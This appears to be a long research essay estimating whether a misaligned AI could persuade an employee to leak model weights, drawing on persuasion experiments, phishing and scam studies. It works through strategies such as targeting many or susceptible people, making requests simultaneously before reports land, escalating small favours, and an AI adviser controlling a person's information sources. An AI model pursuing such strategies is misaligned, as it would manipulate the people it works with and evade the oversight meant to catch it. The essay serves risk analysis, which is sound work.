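Tadepalli goes further, arguing that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that beat expert humans in studies, so we should see effects if that ability carried over to the real world. He finds no evidence that it does. Linch agrees that AIs probably don't beat professionals outside the laboratory, but stresses that this is hard to know. That caution seems right, because a campaign that gained a few thousand votes through chatbots might leave no visible trace, and a company whose employee leaked something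 after talking to an AI might never find out why. The lack of visible effects is decent evidence against cheap, powerful persuasion of whole populations, but much weaker evidence against the persuasion of one employee.

An AI can also get her attention more easily than a campaign can get a voter's, because if she uses it at work, she reads what it writes every day. But her view is probably harder to shift than the views of people in the experiments, because she has thought about her job, while some of them may hardly have thought about the policy they were discussing. Her salary, her reputation and possibly her freedom also depend on leaving the files where they are.

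### What would count against this view

Sceptics can accept that AI shifts opinions on average and that some volunteers lose AI-box games, so more results of either kind shouldn't change their minds much. Their view would be weakened more if an AI limited to human speed and message length clearly persuaded better than coached experts, and if each new model did so by a wider margin. That would mean greater intelligence made the same number of words more persuasive.

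The trade argument would be weakened if people gave up something they valued for what they knew was an AI, and it offered them only conversation. There is already some evidence of this. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AIs got people to give more real money to charity than the human experts did. But most people already approve of charity, so this doesn't show that an AI can get them to do something they oppose. The arguments from circumstances and suggestibility would be weakened if an AI persuaded randomly chosen people who had said beforehand that they would refuse, and if those it persuaded scored low on suggestibility as often as high.

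One experiment could test most of this. Researchers might give each of 30 randomly chosen people £200 and a secret code, and have them promise another participant not to reveal the code. Anyone who revealed it to an AI during a week of conversation would lose the money. Suppose a sceptic predicted that at most one person in twenty would reveal the code. If the true rate were one in twenty, the chance of five or more of the 30 revealing it would be less than 2%. Five people revealing it would therefore be strong evidence against that prediction, although a success rate of one in six is far from reliable persuasion.

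A sceptic could fairly object that losing £200 is much less serious than losing a career. But they should then say in advance how large a loss would be enough. Otherwise they can dismiss any successful experiment by saying the participants had too little to lose.

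## The view that only some people would be persuaded, and that some may be enough

Suppose the sceptic's prediction is right and at most one person in twenty would reveal the code. An AI would then be unlikely to persuade one particular administrator. But if twenty people have the same access, it could fail with nineteen of them and still get the files by persuading the other one. On this middle view, an AI may never be able to reliably persuade a person named in advance, but it doesn't need to if it can choose its targets.

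*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* applies the argument to political power. An AI could help a "portfolio" of human proxies, people who act on its behalf, and put more effort into those who make progress. According to the essay, most people who try to take over a country fail, and luck plays a part, but an AI that backs many candidates doesn't have to know in advance which will be lucky. On the middle view, the AI can take whichever followers come, as Hitler and Muhammad did.

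### Many attempts at a low rate

Suppose each target independently has a 2% chance of doing what the AI asks. The chance that 100 targets all refuse is then 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one gives in is about 87%. With 114 targets, that chance reaches 90%.

Criminals already work this way. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders about romance-baiting scams, in which fraudsters befriend or court strangers by text before steering them into fake cryptocurrency investments. Workers send messages in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number. In the first few conversations they find out a person's job, family background, hobbies and investment experience, and their team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff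 worked on finding targets and winning their trust, so pursuing the wrong person wasted a lot of staff time. An AI could be less selective, because it can keep many conversations going at once.

The same researchers tested an AI on 22 volunteers, who each spent seven days texting two strangers without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each stranger recommended a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) installed the AI's app, and about four (18%) installed the human's. The human partners had only six hours of training, so real scammers might have done better. With so few volunteers, the AI's true rate could be anywhere from roughly 25% to 70%. Even the top of that range is well short of nine in ten, and the request was trivial. But at a rate of 46%, an AI that tried four independent targets would have a better than 90% chance of persuading at least one. The rate for persuading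 someone to copy a model's weights would surely be much lower, though nobody knows how much lower, and the 2% above is only an illustration.

An AI may also learn to pick out susceptible people without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to get good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use, and some gave better ratings when it encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others proper advice. But the researchers had written hints of gullibility into those users' descriptions, and a real person may reveal much less.

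Recognising susceptible people matters most if the 2% is an average over very different people. Suppose ten people in a hundred each have a 20% chance of giving in and the other ninety have none. An AI that could identify those ten would have about an 89% chance of persuading at least one of them in ten attempts. Needing so few attempts is a large advantage if each one risks discovery.

### When somebody reports it

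Suppose an AI approaches targets one at a time, and each has a 2% chance of giving in, a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ends the campaign, and a 93% chance of doing neither. Successes and alarms occur in a ratio of two to five, so the AI has a two in seven chance, or about 29%, of succeeding before an alarm. A longer list of targets hardly helps, because the first success or alarm comes after about 14 targets on average. For a 90% chance of succeeding first, the chance of an alarm would have to be one-ninth the chance of success, or about 0.2% per target.

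If the AI could pick out the ten most susceptible people, its chances would be much better. If each person had a 20% chance of being persuaded and a 5% chance of raising an alarm, the AI would persuade someone before anyone raised an alarm about three times in four. Susceptible people may also be less likely to report the AI, which would improve its chances further.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied a company that sent 14,733 of its employees eight fake phishing emails each over 15 months. Employees did something dangerous, such as submitting a password, in response to about 4.1% of the emails, and reported 9.4%. If a single report had ended the campaign, and nobody both fell for an email and reported it, an attacker who tried employees one by one would have succeeded before being reported about 31% of the time, which is close to the invented example.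 People whose jobs involved frequent and varied computer use reported 22% of the emails. If administrators reported an AI's requests at that rate, and 2% gave in, the AI would succeed before being reported only about one time in twelve.

A week of conversation may be harder to report than an email, because if the AI spends six days being friendly and useful, the administrator has nothing to report until the seventh. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, some volunteers suspected that their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them ended up convinced that it was human. The researchers also ran 250 computer-generated romance-baiting conversations through moderation tools from Google, OpenAI and Meta. None of the tools correctly identified any of them, though Meta's flagged almost all of the tax scams in a separate test. The romance messages looked harmless one at a time, so a company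 would have to examine whole conversations or wait for an employee to report one.

The AI could also make all its requests at once. If it asked 100 people in the same minute, and the act was over before anyone responded to a report, its chance of success would return to 87%, as if nobody had reported it. It would have to be quick, because in the phishing study about 10% of the reports came within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. That might be long enough to change a permission but not to move a very large set of files.

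### What one attempt does to the next

The AI's 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts also depends on the attempts being independent, and people who work together have a lot in common. For example, there might be an even chance that the company has warned its staff about this kind of approach. If it has, nobody gives in, and if it hasn't, each person has a 4% chance of giving in. The average chance per person is still 2%, but the AI's chance of at least one success falls to about 49%.

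The attempts in the phishing study were not fully independent. If every employee had had the same independent chance of falling for each email, about 4,200 would have fallen for at least one and 600 for more than one. In fact, 3,747 fell for at least one and 896 for more than one, so the successes were concentrated in fewer people. This was partly because only some employees saw warnings on the emails. The departure from independence is fairly small, but the company staggered its emails and didn't announce the exercise. A hundred colleagues who all received odd requests from the same AI would have much more reason to compare notes.

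*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument with a friend who thought that this kind of reaction would defeat an AI. The friend believed there is "mostly an efficient market for power", in which people notice strange events, adapt and push back, so a society can't be hacked from one minute to the next as a computer can. The essay argues that dictators have taken power despite resistance and kept it for life. It adds that Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity, and that an AI could also wait for one.

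The reply weakens the idea that societies always defend themselves in time. But Lenin's opponents couldn't switch him off, as a company might an AI. If the administrator's colleague reports the AI on Tuesday and the company believes him, the AI may have no chance to wait for a better moment. Waiting mainly helps an AI that nobody has noticed or that has already escaped.

Some evidence supports the friend. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants talked to a manipulative AI, and some of them saw its manipulation flagged during the conversation. The flags reduced how much their beliefs changed. By the end, after the researchers had told everyone about the manipulation, both groups trusted AI in general less. Discovering an attempt therefore seems to make people more wary of other AIs too, at least for a while. An undiscovered attempt might have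 the opposite effect, because the AI can learn from the refusal and improve its next approach.

### When only one or two people will do

None of this helps the AI much if it can't choose whom to persuade. If it has a 2% chance of persuading each administrator, it has about a 22% chance of persuading at least one of a dozen with the same access, about 4% with two, and 2% with one. If the company's rules require two people to approve a transfer, the AI has to persuade both. The chance of that is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500, if their decisions are independent. It would be higher if the first person to give in then helped persuade the other.

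The AI could try many times to persuade the same person, but the attempts are likely to be far from independent. *my brush with superhuman persuasion* is a first-person account of a similar test with human persuaders. On a site where people bet play money on future events, the writer opened a question about whether users could persuade him to settle it as "yes", and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no". A couple of hundred people placed bets, and many spent the month trying to persuade him. He found persuasion "thermostatic", meaning that the harder one side pushed, the harder the other pushed back. One reader objected that peer pressure works the other way, since each person who tells you to drink makes it easier for the next to join in.

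Both patterns occur, but the pushback in this case came from people who could see the attempts and had bet on the outcome. The administrator's conversation is private, so it has no such opponents unless she tells someone about it. The writer eventually gave in, although at the start he would have put the chance of that at only 20%. By then people had pledged about $4,000 to charity, so his giving in is poor evidence that words alone can persuade someone. He had also set up the experiment himself and had little to lose.

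An AI could regain some choice over whom to persuade by looking for a go-between. Many people might be able to influence the administrator, and the AI would need to win over only one of them. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a likeable AI with several talented people attached to it, who win it a politician's favor or discredit its critics. But the go-between then has to persuade the administrator and may fail. If he succeeds, his friendship with her may have influenced her more than anything the AI wrote.

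The people who are easiest to persuade may not be the people with access. The same reader thought security experts and engineers would be the most useful followers, but that they seemed surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to AI. According to the essay, though, the people who run AI companies would be far more susceptible than most, because they are selected for expecting AI to turn out well and are biased towards things they helped to create. This seems plausible if the AI is persuading them to trust it with more responsibility, but less so if it is persuading them to do something that would alarm their staff and boards. Both claims rest on personal impressions alone. Only a handful of people run AI companies, so an AI that needed one of them would again have to persuade a particular person.

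### An adviser instead of a stranger

If the AI can't choose an easier target, it might be able to make its target easier to persuade. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues against comparing the AI to a salesman. In its story, a politician trusts the AI because it has usually been right, and when he looks for confirmation, he finds more of the AI's work.

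Suppose the politician starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that his longtime adviser is undermining him. He then gets the same warning from four sources: the AI, his chief of staff, a think-tank report and his constituents. Say each warning is three times as likely if the adviser is disloyal as if he is loyal. If the sources are independent, the odds go from 1:19 to 81:19, and he should be 81% sure. If all four warnings come from the AI, they amount to a single warning, and he should be only about 14% sure. An AI adviser that controls the other three sources can make one warning look like four, which a stranger in a chat window cannot do.

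One of the three objections the essay answers is that governments will be slow to adopt AI. In response, it cites the US defence secretary's announcement in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. This shows access, but not that officials would trust an AI's opinion of a close colleague.

Another objection is that people are stubborn about things they have reason not to believe. The essay answers that politicians who distrust a very capable AI will work more slowly and lose to rivals who trust it. This is convincing for the hundreds of small decisions a politician makes each week, but he can take an afternoon to check before he drops an adviser he has known for years.

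According to the essay, the lie may survive attempts to expose it. The AI may filter out the correction, and tobacco executives maintained for years that smoking was safe while others tried to correct them. A rival AI could expose the lie, but the politician might conclude only that AIs often disagree. The essay still recommends placing rival AIs where they can catch each other's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one AI coordinate across a government. Both measures would make the politician's sources more independent.

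Some experimental evidence suggests that people don't notice when an adviser works against them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a study by Sabour and colleagues, who gave AI advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% would otherwise have chosen badly, that increase would mean 56% to 67% did. An adviser can also steer a choice by deciding which options to show. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* gives the example of a product search that returns a few items out of hundreds and presents a sponsored one as attractively as possible.

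The trusted-adviser argument is probably the best reason to think an AI could persuade a particular person of something important, but it assumes the AI has more than a text conversation. To control what the administrator sees in the same way, the AI would have to write her manager's emails and the records she uses to check them. It might then not need to persuade her to break a rule, because it could forge the approval.

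## What a single conversation does to one person's opinion

Without forged emails or a planted report, the AI has only its conversation with the administrator. Researchers have measured the effect of one conversation on people's opinions more thoroughly than anything else in this dispute. They find large average effects, but we can't tell from an average alone how likely the AI is to change her mind.

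### AI against elite debaters

The best comparison with human persuaders comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The fourth measured donations to charity. In the other three, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with a partner who argued for that position. The partner was either an AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, or a person, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. After a conversation of up to ten turns, which typically took about 14 minutes, participants rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract any change caused by just chatting and answering the same question twice.

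The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They held a four-round persuasion tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete with the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did compared with the AI. Later, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

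| Human persuaders | Number | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's average effect was about 13 points, or closer to 14 in the experiment with the coached debaters. No individual human persuader clearly matched it. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

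This gives some support to Scott Alexander's argument that persuasion can probably go further than the best human persuader has taken it. On a 100-point scale, elite debaters beat ordinary people by less than 4 points, and the AI beat the debaters by more than 4. But the results also suggest that skill makes only a modest difference to this task, at least among humans. If years of training add only 3 or 4 points, the AI's lead of another 4 or 5 is weak evidence that an AI could make someone believe whatever it liked.

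The debaters also picked the issues they expected to argue most persuasively, and the AI argued the same ones. Average effects would probably be smaller on a subject participants had already thought hard about, as the administrator has about her job. On the other hand, the persuaders were all strangers to the participants, and the administrator might know the AI well.

Comparisons from before mid-2025 found no such lead. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. The AI was ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, which allows comparison between studies that use different scales.) But the search for studies ended in May 2025, the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet,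 and in seven of the 12 comparisons people read one fixed message instead of having a conversation. AI has probably become more persuasive since then, but it is hard to say by how much because the newer experiments changed the format as well as the models.

### Why the AI won

In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second. The researchers therefore made some of the AIs wait about a minute and a half before each reply and write only about 50 words. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

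The researchers think the number of factual claims explains much of the AI's lead. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. The restrictions also lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of how enjoyable the AI was and how well it understood them fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

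This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Coaching raised the number of claims the debaters made by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they then made between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive or something else they did made up the difference. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more.

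The data don't show why extra claims help, and the reason matters for the administrator. Each claim might add a little. A long list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims. If long lists work by including the right argument, a week of conversation would let the AI try many more arguments on her. If they work mainly by looking impressive, she should be harder to persuade than the participants were, because she knows the subject and has time to check the claims.

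The British research that Simon describes also suggests that information persuades people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants and 707 political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its average effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 when it was just told to be as persuasive as possible. This instruction could also make a model less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with it, compared with 78% with other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. A Llama model told to use fabricated information made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

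The same experiments included a crude version of Mowshowitz's imagined AI, which tests each message on a simulated listener. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn, the first model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the average effect of openly available models, but only about 0.6 points for leading commercial ones. The result suggests that choosing among a good model's replies adds little, but it doesn't refute Mowshowitz, because his AI would look many messages ahead and know its listener much better.

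Some evidence suggests that giving people more information doesn't make an AI more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. It tested the British research's instruction to concentrate on facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers didn't move people any further, but conversations that suggested an action, such as signing a petition, did. That last pattern may be misleading, because an AI might suggest a petition mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

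Both sets of results could be right. GPT-5 typically wrote about 1,100 words per conversation, so more evidence may have added little, and the instruction may have displaced something that worked better. The results for the restricted AI show that an AI is much less persuasive when it has to write slowly and briefly, but not that adding more facts will keep making it more persuasive.

### What an average of 10 points can hide

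An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale could come from everyone moving by 10, in which case the AI's influence is reliable but weak. It could also come from one person in eight moving by 80 while the rest don't move, in which case the AI completely changes one person's mind and fails with the other seven. Some people may also move away from the AI's position. If half the participants moved 30 points towards it and half moved 10 points away, the average would again be 10.

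The ratings can rule out some of these possibilities. Only someone who starts at 20 or below can rise by 80 points, and if one person in eight had done so, a graph of the ratings afterwards would probably show a cluster of converts near the top. Researchers could learn a lot from a graph of how much each person's rating changed, compared with the same graph for the control group, whose ratings also change a little. The published results are mostly averages, but Hackenburg and colleagues have put their data online, so somebody else could probably draw the graph.

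Even a very large average shift can leave people on the side where they started. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. Among people who had initially disagreed, these conversations shifted opinion by 26.5 points on average. Someone who began at 20 and moved by that much would end up at 46.5, still opposed but less strongly.

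The problem is worse when the average is small. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues studied AI persuasion in three elections. An early version of their results for the 2024 US presidential election showed shifts of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. One of the journal's reviewers objected that a voter who goes from 100 to 98 hasn't changed much, and asked for a separate analysis of people who crossed 50.

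Counting people who cross the midpoint comes closer to measuring a change of outlook, but it includes someone who moves from 49 to 51 and misses someone who moves from 5 to 45. It can also rank persuaders differently than average shift does, because a larger average shift doesn't necessarily mean more people change sides. When Chen and colleagues had models argue against a $15 minimum wage, GPT-4.1 moved people further than Grok 4 on a five-point scale, but Grok had a slightly larger effect on which side people took. These differences were small enough to be chance.

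### From 40% to 60%

Suppose researchers ask people like the administrator whether powerful models should be public. Without a conversation, 40% say yes. After a conversation with the AI, 60% do. The AI persuaded at least 20% of them. It may have persuaded more if it also led some people who would have said yes to say no, perhaps because they dislike being pushed. Each column below describes 100 people and fits the results exactly.

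| How people would answer | Nobody put off | 10 put off | 40 put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, with or without the conversation | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| No, with or without the conversation | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Yes only after the conversation | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Yes only without the conversation | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The conversation could therefore have changed anywhere from 20% to 60% of people from no to yes. The share must be at least 20%, because the total saying yes rose by that much, and at most 60%, because only 60% say yes afterwards.

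The administrator's employer should care most about the people who would otherwise say no, who number 60 in every column. The conversation persuades 20 of them if it puts nobody off, and all 60 if it puts off everyone who would have agreed without it. The same pair of percentages is therefore consistent with any success rate from one in three to 100%.

A bigger experiment would measure the 40% and the 60% more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the conversation changed a particular person's answer. Each participant either has the conversation or doesn't, so researchers see only one of that person's two possible answers. They could ask the same person before and after the conversation, but to credit it with any change, they would have to assume that her answer would otherwise have stayed the same. Some people change their answers just because someone asks twice. Researchers also can't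 undo the conversation to see how she would have answered without it.

Assumptions can narrow the range a lot. If the conversation turned nobody against the AI's position, it persuaded exactly 20% of people. If it turned at most 5% against that position, it persuaded between 20% and 25%. A share of 60% is hard to believe, because the conversation would have had to reverse everyone's answer. But it would also be surprising if nobody reacted against pressure from an AI, so the true share is probably somewhat above 20%.

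### People who start out opposed

Researchers can also narrow the range by looking only at people who disagree at the start, since few of them would say yes without the conversation. Suppose 5% of these people would say yes if asked again without talking to the AI, and 35% say yes after talking to it. The conversation can't have changed more than 5% from yes to no, so it must have persuaded between 30% and 35%.

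In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked participants for their views on two policies, allowed no neutral answers, and had the AI argue against whatever each person had said. One policy would let immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Among people who opposed it, support was 31 percentage points higher after a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in the comparison group, and 19 points higher after one with Grok 4. Among opponents of the other policy, a $15 minimum wage, support was 20 points higher with Claude and 13 points higher with Grok.

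Leaving aside sampling error, Claude must have changed the answers of at least 31% of the opponents of the college policy. The true share could be higher by up to the share who would have switched anyway. If 10% of the comparison group had switched, for example, the upper limit would be 41%. Claude's effect on people who started out in favour of the policy was only 7 percentage points, so the same model can do well or badly depending on which side it argues and with whom.

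Hackenburg and colleagues report a higher share of people who switched sides. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Some of the 48% might have switched without any persuasion, so the AI won over at most 48% of opponents.

The 48% rate is far below the 90% that reliable persuasion would require. The conversations were short, and the positions concerned ordinary policy questions, on which people can change their minds without losing anything. An AI with a week might do better, but a request that threatened the person's career would presumably lower the rate.

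Even a success rate for opponents in general doesn't show how much the outcome depends on the person and how much on luck. If a conversation persuades 30% of opponents, each of them might have a 30% chance of changing their mind, depending on how the conversation goes, or 30% of them might be certain to change their minds and the rest certain not to. A company that knows only that its administrator is an opponent should put her chance at about 30% in both cases. But trying again with her can improve the AI's chances if the outcome depends mostly on luck, and will achieve little if it depends mostly on who she is.

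### What it means to beat the experts

Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as "reliably more persuasive" than expert humans. They mean that its average lead is too consistent to be chance. AI could have that lead and still fail to persuade people most of the time, just as a drug that cures 15% of patients may be reliably better than one that cures 10% and still leave most patients uncured.

A lead in the averages can also be hard to notice in individual cases. Suppose that changes of opinion follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points (a made-up figure), and that the AI's average is 4.6 points higher than the debaters'. If we picked one person at random from those who talked to the AI and one from those who talked to a debater, the AI's partner would have moved further only about 56% of the time.

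The administrator may have held out against skilled human persuaders before and expect to do the same with an AI. Her record is some evidence that she would, but it isn't a guarantee. Among the participants who started out opposed, at most 34% supported the position after talking to a human expert, so at least 66% held out. After talking to an AI, 48% supported it. Even if the AI won over everyone the humans would have, it must also have won over another 14% of opponents, or about a fifth of those who would have held out against a human.

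## Whether a week adds much to one conversation

In the experiments with champion debaters, almost half of the people who started out disagreeing with an AI supported its position after a conversation of about 14 minutes. An AI could have seven such conversations with the administrator in a week. If the outcome depended only on luck, each conversation would have an independent 48% chance of changing her mind on a question of policy, and the chance that all seven failed would be 0.52⁷, or about 1%. The six conversations after the first would add nothing if the outcome depended only on who she is.

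For a harder request, repetition alone would probably fail. If one conversation has a 2% chance of getting her to copy the weights, seven equally good ones have at most about a 13% chance. To succeed nine times in ten, the AI would need an average chance of about 28% per conversation. A week could make it reliable at this only if something changed during that time that made the later conversations work much better than the first.

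### What could change between conversations

A week could change how much the person trusts the AI. An AI that has spent six days helping the administrator with her work can ask for a favour on the seventh almost as a colleague would. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, describes a randomised trial in which Kirk and colleagues followed chatbot users over time. They found that varying how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship had some effects on how attached people became. Letting it draw on earlier conversations had no effect on how appealing people found it or on their social and emotional health, so memory alone is apparently not enough to win someone over. Even a user who becomes attached may refuse a serious request.

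Over a week, the AI would also learn more about her. Tailoring messages to the participant added only 0.43 points on average in the British experiments of 2025, even though Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's own written explanation of their view. But what she resents or fears probably matters more when the AI is asking her to break a rule at work, and she might take several days to reveal it.

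A week also leaves time for a series of small requests. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian housewives to let a team of men spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing the products they used. Of the women who had not been called before, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap by telephone three days earlier. When the first call only introduced the organisation and asked for nothing, 28% agreed, so the small favour seems to have mattered more than the contact. Each group had only 36 women, and later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. The administrator's AI might ask her to explain the access rules, then to run a harmless script, then to change a permission. Each step would make the next seem less unusual, but it would also give her another chance to wonder where the requests were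 leading.

The extra days could also work against the AI. They give her time to reconsider or ask a colleague, and she may have heard its best arguments partway through the week and be bored with the subject. People don't seem to tire of a persuasive AI within a single conversation. Participants in the British experiments could stop after two turns and keep their fixed fee, but they stayed for seven on average. However, they didn't have to discuss the same issue again the next day.

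### How seven sessions might add up

How much a week adds depends on whether the later sessions keep working, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. Suppose the administrator rates the idea that powerful models should be public at 20 out of 100, and the AI wants to move her to 100, a gap of 80 points. If each daily session closes 10% of the remaining gap, the first moves her by 8 points and the second by 7.2. After seven sessions, the AI has closed 52% of the gap (1 − 0.9⁷), and she is at about 62.

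If the fraction instead halves each day, the sessions close 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% of whatever gap remains. After a week, the AI has closed only about 19% of the original gap, and she is at about 35, still opposed. The total stays at about 19% however long the AI continues.

| Assumption | After 1 session | After 3 | After 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session closes 10% of the remaining gap | 10% | 27% | 52% |
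| The same, but 3% of the ground gained fades each day | 10% | 26% | 48% |
| The fraction halves each day | 10% | 17% | 19% |

Forgetting at 3% a day makes little difference over a week. What matters far more is how quickly new sessions lose their force.

Experiments on single conversations can't show which assumption is closer to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional factual claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, an AI that made 25 new claims a day for a week would make 175 claims and gain more than 50 points. But the estimate comes from comparing persuasion strategies in conversations that lasted about nine minutes. The 175th claim on one subject would probably be less persuasive than the first, and an AI might run out of good claims well before then.

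### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot he had built to argue covertly against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much.

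The standard deviation measures how spread out a set of ratings is. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each rating and the set's average. The ratings 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, for example, have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. If participants' ratings had been spread that widely on a 100-point scale, the open conversation would have moved the average by about 7 points and the eight weeks of covert argument by less than 1. If opinions followed a bell curve, someone in the middle would move past about 14% of other people after the open conversation and just over 1% after the covert argument.

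When the question about the policy allowed only two answers, the differences were 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 point for the covert argument. The 21-point difference is in line with Chen, Kalla and Le's earlier comparison of seven models, in which two models raised support among a policy's opponents by 13 to 31 points. Participants in that comparison hadn't spent weeks using a chatbot beforehand. Those in Kalla's experiment had, though not the persuasive version, and the open conversation doesn't seem to have worked unusually well on them. This weakly suggests that being used to chatbots doesn't make people much easier to persuade, but the policies differed, and the models may have too.

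The covert effect is small enough that the true effect could be zero. If the three groups were the same size, the standard error of a difference between two of them (roughly, how far chance typically moves it) would be about 0.04 standard deviations, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's initial opinions. With a standard error of 0.04, the upper end of the 95% range would be about 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation.

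Timing may explain part of the gap, because an open conversation has its greatest effect straight afterwards, whereas covert remarks made in the second week have had six weeks to fade. But timing can't explain most of it. Even if the open conversation lost 60% of its effect over a month, as the conversations in the British experiments roughly did, the remaining effect would be 0.14 standard deviations, four times that of the covert argument.

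### Why the covert argument did so little

Three explanations seem possible: hiding the aim weakened the argument, the topic rarely came up, or the chatbot argued weakly when the topic did come up.

Hiding the aim probably didn't weaken persuasion much by itself. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested openness instead, on 60 British policy positions that AI had argued for successfully in earlier research. Before the chat, some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and gave its exact instructions. This reduced persuasion by at least 2 points on every position. The statistical method pulls the estimates for individual positions towards the overall average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but the direction is clear. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested a weaker disclosure on people who believed conspiracy theories. Some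 participants learned that the AI would try to persuade them, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. Telling them reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the result was uncertain, ranging from a reduction of about 6 points to an increase of about 2.5. An AI that had no instructions to persuade, and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced belief by 11.6 points.

These results suggest that people are at least as easy to persuade when they don't know the AI's aim. But an AI that has to hide its aim can't raise the subject out of nowhere, return to it after the user changes topic, or answer an unrelated question with a long list of facts about it. This may have weakened Kalla's chatbot by keeping its arguments short and rare.

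The small effect could be entirely due to how few users discussed the policy. If it came up with only 9% or 10% of users, and covert argument moved each of them as much as the open conversation did, the average over everyone would be about 0.034 standard deviations, the effect Kalla found. The average would be the same if everyone discussed the policy and covert argument was only about a tenth as effective as open argument. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know who discussed the policy and how often, and to compare those people with similar users of the ordinary chatbot who also discussed it.

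Covert influence can be much larger when someone is already working on the question. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports a study in which 2,500 people consulted a biased AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty. Their own views moved towards the AI's position, and telling them about the bias beforehand or afterwards didn't reduce the effect.

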